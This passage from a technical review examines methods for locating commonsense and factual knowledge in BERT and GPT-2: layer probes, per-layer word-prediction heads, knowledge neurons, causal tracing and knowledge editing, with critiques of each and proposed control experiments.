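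For example, BERT's design allows a hypothetical path in which a feed-forward network in layer 1 adds the information that birds live in the countryside to the vector of "bird". A head in layer 4 could then carry this information to "countryside", and a head in layer 7 could carry the result to CLS. Layer 11 could amplify it so that a linear classifier can separate good candidates from bad ones. Head scoring would pick out layer 4 and a CLS probe would pick out layer 7 or above, although the association comes from the weights of layer 1.

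In this design, a link can affect CLS only in layers after the one that forms it, so a CLS probe on layer 0 can't detect any commonsense link made by that layer's heads.

The plateau in accuracy, at about 33% from layer 3 to layer 9, has a similar explanation. Each layer adds its results to the vector it received, so information in the CLS vector can persist through later layers that contribute nothing to it. The lower layers could have added the information by layer 3 and the later ones could have left it there, so the plateau does not mean that all seven layers store commonsense knowledge.

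A researcher could check this by training a second set of classifiers on the average vector of the answer's tokens. If these classifiers beat chance in layers 0 to 2 while the CLS classifiers don't, the step at layer 3 marks where the information reaches CLS. The researcher should also run the new classifiers without the question, because the answer's tokens contain much more information about the candidate itself than an early CLS vector does.

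### Predicting a hidden word from every layer

Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020), in *BERTnesia*, measured knowledge in the form that BERT was trained to produce. They gave it sentences with a missing word, such as "Rocks are ___", where the answer is "solid". Normally BERT makes such predictions only from its top layer, with a word-prediction head, a small network that converts the vector at the hidden position into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Wallat and colleagues made a new head for each layer:

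1. Freeze BERT and attach a copy of the pretrained word-prediction head to one layer.
2. Train only this head, which has about 24 million parameters, to predict masked words in Wikipedia text of about two million tokens.
3. Give the model the test sentences and rank the vocabulary by probability.
4. Record a hit if the correct word comes first.

They used 12,514 sentences from ConceptNet and three sets of encyclopedic facts. The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages in their appendix.

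| Test sentences | Number | Right in the last layer | Right in at least one layer | Share of these that the last layer misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 12,514 | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| T-REx (Wikipedia facts) | 34,017 | 29% | 34% | 15% |
| Google-RE (births and deaths) | 5,528 | 10% | 15% | 33% |
| SQuAD (rewritten questions) | 305 | 13% | 20% | 35% |

In their text, Wallat and colleagues report that the last layer misses a share of 18% for T-REx and roughly a third for the other three sets. For example, BERT correctly completes "Rocky Balboa was born in" with "Philadelphia" in layer 9, but this answer drops to rank 26 in the last layer.

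Accuracy increases through the network, steeply after layer 7. Wallat and colleagues infer that BERT stores relational knowledge mostly in its last few layers, but that a considerable part appears in intermediate layers and is then lost.

The steep growth is weak evidence about where BERT stores the knowledge. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test is the task BERT was trained on, and that the last layers specialise in it. Pretraining required the vector in layer 5 only to hold something that the layers above could use, not to identify the missing word. Layer 5 might already contain the relevant information about rocks, but in a form that the new head can't convert into "solid", or at the position of "rocks" instead of the hidden word.

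Starting the new heads from BERT's pretrained head may also favour the top layers. In the 2020 paper, heads that started from random weights did about as well as these in the early and middle layers but worse in the last few. The extended version, *BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2021), reports no significant difference in performance, only that the randomly started heads took longer to train. If the 2020 result is correct, part of the top layers' advantage comes from the pretrained head, which was trained on far more text.

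The claim about forgetting has a different problem. The figure of 21% counts a sentence as known if any of the twelve layers gets it right, which gives the model twelve attempts. Some of the extra hits will be lucky. The last layer misses 85% of the ConceptNet sentences. If each of the other 11 heads had a separate 0.7% chance of getting a missed sentence right, the total would rise by

$$0.85 \times \left[1 - (1 - 0.007)^{11}\right] \approx 0.063$$

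or 6.3 points, about the same as the reported rise from 15% to 21%. A head could have such a success rate just by guessing common words. The heads' guesses aren't really independent, so this calculation doesn't show that the whole increase is luck, but it shows how little luck would be needed.

A suitable control would be to train twelve heads on the last layer, each from a different random start and on different text, and count the sentences that at least one of them completes correctly. If the twelve layers together complete more sentences correctly than these heads do, only the difference would be evidence of knowledge that the last layer lacks.

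### What fine-tuning removes

Wallat and colleagues repeated the test on versions of BERT they had fine-tuned for other tasks. The last column gives the error (loss) in predicting masked Wikipedia words, where lower is better.

| Model | ConceptNet, last layer | ConceptNet, any layer | Word-prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 15% | 21% | 2.12 |
| Ranking of web passages | 12% | 19% | 2.06 |
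| Masked words in web passages | 11% | 17% | 1.93 |
| Masked words in SQuAD texts | 9% | 16% | 1.76 |
| Question answering, SQuAD 2 | 8% | 16% | 2.78 |
| Question answering, SQuAD 1 | 7% | 15% | 2.93 |

Training on SQuAD 1, where the model marks the answer to a question in a given passage, more than halves the last layer's ConceptNet score but lowers the score for all layers together by less than a third. On the T-REx facts, the fine-tuned models that Wallat and colleagues plot hardly differ from the original up to layer 5. Much of the loss therefore probably reflects a change in how the top layers present information, while some of the information remains in lower layers.

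Losing the ability to predict words can't be the whole explanation, because the two models with further masked-word training predict Wikipedia words better than the original BERT but complete fewer ConceptNet sentences. Some associations may have weakened, or the new texts may have made other words more likely in the test sentences.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Probes show what a researcher can extract from a layer. To find the parts that supply the knowledge, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, examined the feed-forward networks of BERT-base. For a token's vector $h$, and leaving out constants, such a network computes

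$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = \mathrm{gelu}(h W_1)\, W_2$$

The first matrix, $W_1$, turns the vector's 768 numbers into 3,072 activations, which Dai and colleagues call neurons. The gelu function suppresses most negative values, and the second matrix, $W_2$, converts the activations back into 768 numbers. Each neuron can work like a memory entry, with $W_1$ determining which inputs activate it and $W_2$ determining what it then adds to the vector.

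The researchers looked for neurons that help BERT complete factual sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They used integrated gradients, which Cui and colleagues applied to attention weights, to score each neuron's effect on the probability of the correct word, and repeated this for several wordings of each fact. They kept neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum in most of the wordings, to exclude those that respond to grammar or to particular words. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations.

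Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct word by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. As a comparison, Dai and colleagues also changed neurons selected by activation alone, which had almost no effect.

The 29% drop is less independent than it looks. Because the method varies one neuron at a time, a neuron's score is simply the probability of the correct word at its normal activation $\bar{w}$ minus the probability when the neuron is set to zero:

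$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

Dai and colleagues thus chose neurons whose removal lowers the probability of the correct word, so removing them was bound to lower it. The neurons' response to new text is better evidence. Their average activation was 0.485 on web sentences that mention both parts of a fact, 0.019 on sentences with only the first part, and −0.018 on random sentences.

Most of these neurons are in the top layers, which seems to confirm the results from word prediction. But Dai and colleagues measured neurons only at the position of the hidden word. If a feed-forward network in a lower layer adds "Dublin" to the vector of "Ireland", and attention then carries it to the hidden word, they would not have measured the neuron that supplied it. The top layers have to turn the information at the hidden position into a specific word, so their neurons may mainly do this rather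 than store the fact.

Their editing experiment fits this interpretation. To replace one answer with another, they subtracted the old answer's word vector from the selected neurons' entries in $W_2$ and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with 0% when they edited the same number of random neurons. This shows that the selected neurons are active for the right facts. But the edit writes a word vector directly into the network shortly before the model predicts a word, so it would also work on neurons that only pass on knowledge from lower layers.

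Dai and colleagues studied encyclopedic facts with one correct answer, such as capitals and birthplaces. They think their method would suit other kinds of knowledge, but they did not test it on common sense, where a prompt such as "Rocks are ___" has many good answers.

### Causal tracing in GPT-2

Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, looked for commonsense knowledge in GPT-2. The task was to judge whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" are plausible. They used causal tracing, a method from earlier work on encyclopedic facts:

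1. Run the model on the statement and record the probability $P$ of the correct judgement.
2. Add random noise to the input vectors of one word, such as "soil", and record the lower probability $P_*$.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original vector at one token and one layer, and record the probability $P_{\text{restored}}$.
4. Repeat step 3 for every token and layer.

The effect of restoring one vector is

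$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_*$$

As an invented example, suppose the noise lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.55, and restoring the vector of "soil" in layer 5 raises it to 0.75. The effect is then 0.20 out of a possible 0.35. Unlike a probe, this method tests whether the model uses the information.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL judged about 51% to 52% of the statements correctly, where chance is 50%, and tracing found no clear location. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was 77% on one dataset and 74% on the other, and tracing identified two regions. One was the last token in the late layers, which Gupta and colleagues call trivial because those vectors already contain most of the information needed to produce the output. The other was the noisy word in the early layers.

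Holding either the feed-forward or the attention outputs at their noisy values then separated the effects of the two parts of a layer. The feed-forward networks of the early layers had the strongest effect, whereas earlier studies of encyclopedic facts had found the strongest effect in the middle layers.

This result may not contradict the BERT results that favour the top layers, because the two methods examine different positions. The early effect is at the words of the statement, while the CLS classifiers and knowledge-neuron tests in BERT covered only the position where the output forms. Gupta and colleagues also found a strong effect near the output, but set it aside.

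However, tracing found a location only after fine-tuning. The method works only on a model that performs well, since noise can't lower an accuracy that is already at chance. The early layers might have held this knowledge since pretraining, or they might have learned to handle plausibility during fine-tuning.

### Why a successful edit doesn't confirm a location

Gupta and colleagues then changed the feed-forward weights of selected layers to correct GPT-2's wrong judgements. They chose the layers using one set of statements and tested them on another. The table shows their results for GPT-2 XL on one of the two datasets, using their layer numbers. The F1 score before editing was 76.5.

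| Word | Layer with the strongest effect in tracing | Layers of the best edit | F1 after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 5 | 1 to 5 | 84.7 |
| Verb | 5 | 6 to 8 | 91.9 |
| Object | 12 | 3 to 5 | 86.7 |

The best fine-tuning edit scored 80.9, so editing the early layers worked better. But for the object, the most successful edit was at least seven layers below the strongest effect. Gupta and colleagues had also searched these lower layers because tracing showed a smaller peak there.

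*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warns against treating a successful edit as confirmation that knowledge was located correctly, which it says many studies do. A successful edit at one location doesn't show that editing works better where the tracing effect is stronger, that the change had to be made at that location, or that no other location would have been better. To test these claims, a researcher has to edit every layer with the same method and compare the results with the tracing profile.

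Tracing and editing can point to different layers because tracing restores information the model already had, while an edit adds a new signal that only has to be strong enough to change the output. That signal can enter at many points along the path, including layers that originally contributed little.

The corrected judgements also didn't generalise well. In a harder test on statements that the model had got wrong, editing at the verb corrected 88%. Accuracy on paraphrases, such as "Ground takes in oil" for "Soil absorbs oil", rose only from 33.6% to 37.4%, and accuracy on supporting facts, such as "Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil", stayed at 31.1%. The edit mostly changed the response to a particular wording. If the edited layers held the general knowledge that soil absorbs liquids, the edit should have improved accuracy on the paraphrases much more.

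### Commonsense knowledge in larger models

*Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) reports that commonsense knowledge is stored across both the attention and feed-forward parts. Its test items come from ATOMIC, a database of everyday events and their consequences. In one item, someone about to get married wants to "live happily ever after". The answers are whole phrases, so the tracing method can't use the probability of a single word. Instead, two language models rate how similar the output is to the expected answer after each restoration.

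The paper traced 100 items for each of 23 relations and counted the three strongest layers for each item as its storage location. These were mainly early and middle layers in the feed-forward networks, but were scattered over most of the model in the attention parts.

Part of this spread could be an artefact, because every item has three strongest layers even if the layers differ only by noise, and those three would then be widely scattered. The method needs a minimum effect size or a comparison with shuffled items before a scattered pattern counts as evidence of distributed storage.

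The paper's own editing results also give attention a small role. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, leaving out one type of edit had these effects:

| Parts edited | Success on the edited items | Score on related commonsense items |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.5 | 7.2 |
| Attention only | 18.8 | 9.3 |
| Feed-forward only | 58.5 | 40.1 |
| Both | 60.3 | 41.7 |

Editing attention as well as the feed-forward networks adds less than two points to either score. This suggests that almost all the useful changes are in the feed-forward networks, although the paper calls attention crucial. As with GPT-2, these results show where an edit works, not necessarily where the original knowledge is stored. Attention could contribute in tracing by moving information that another part of the model had stored.

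### Applying these results to BERT

The result most likely to hold for BERT is the importance of the feed-forward networks. BERT's layers have the same two main parts as GPT layers, and Dai and colleagues found neurons tied to specific facts in BERT itself. If common sense works the same way, the heads with high accuracy are mostly places where BERT moves information or selects related words. Layer 0 could be a partial exception, because its query and key matrices can hold fixed associations between two words.

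The early location is less certain. In GPT-2, the vector for "soil" at the start of a statement can't contain information from later words, so the model has to add information to "soil" without using the rest of the statement. BERT reads in both directions and can combine "soil", "absorbs" and "oil" at any of the three positions from the first layer onward, so it might retrieve the association later or in several places. BERT-base also has 12 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48, so layer 5 is in the middle of BERT-base but near the bottom of GPT-2 XL.

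Li and Subramani's result on word identity (2025) and the result on geographical information in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) make it plausible that early layers contribute. But both concern information about single words, so they don't show where a model combines a question with a candidate answer.

Causal tracing would test this directly in BERT. The fine-tuned model is the natural subject, since it answers 672 of the 1,147 questions correctly:

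1. For each of these questions, add noise to the input vector of the question concept in all five sequences, and record how far the probability of the right answer falls.
2. Restore the original vector at one position and one layer in all five sequences, and measure how much of the probability returns. Candidates differ in length, so treat the answer's tokens as one position.
3. Repeat this for every layer and position.
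4. Repeat it with the feed-forward outputs held at their noisy values, and again with the attention outputs held there.
5. Run the same test with noise on another content word, such as "live", for comparison.

If the noise hardly lowers the probability, BERT doesn't depend much on the question concept, and there is nothing to locate. Otherwise, a strong effect at "bird" in the lowest layers would point to early storage if it disappears in step 4, when the feed-forward outputs stay noisy. A later effect at the answer's tokens would show that the information has moved there, and an effect at CLS would show when it reaches the position the classifier reads.

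Because of BERT's design, restoring the output of layer 11 at CLS must bring back the full probability, and restoring that layer's output at any other position must change nothing. The researcher can use both results to check the code. The researcher should also repeat the analysis on resampled questions, as Méloux and colleagues did for circuits.
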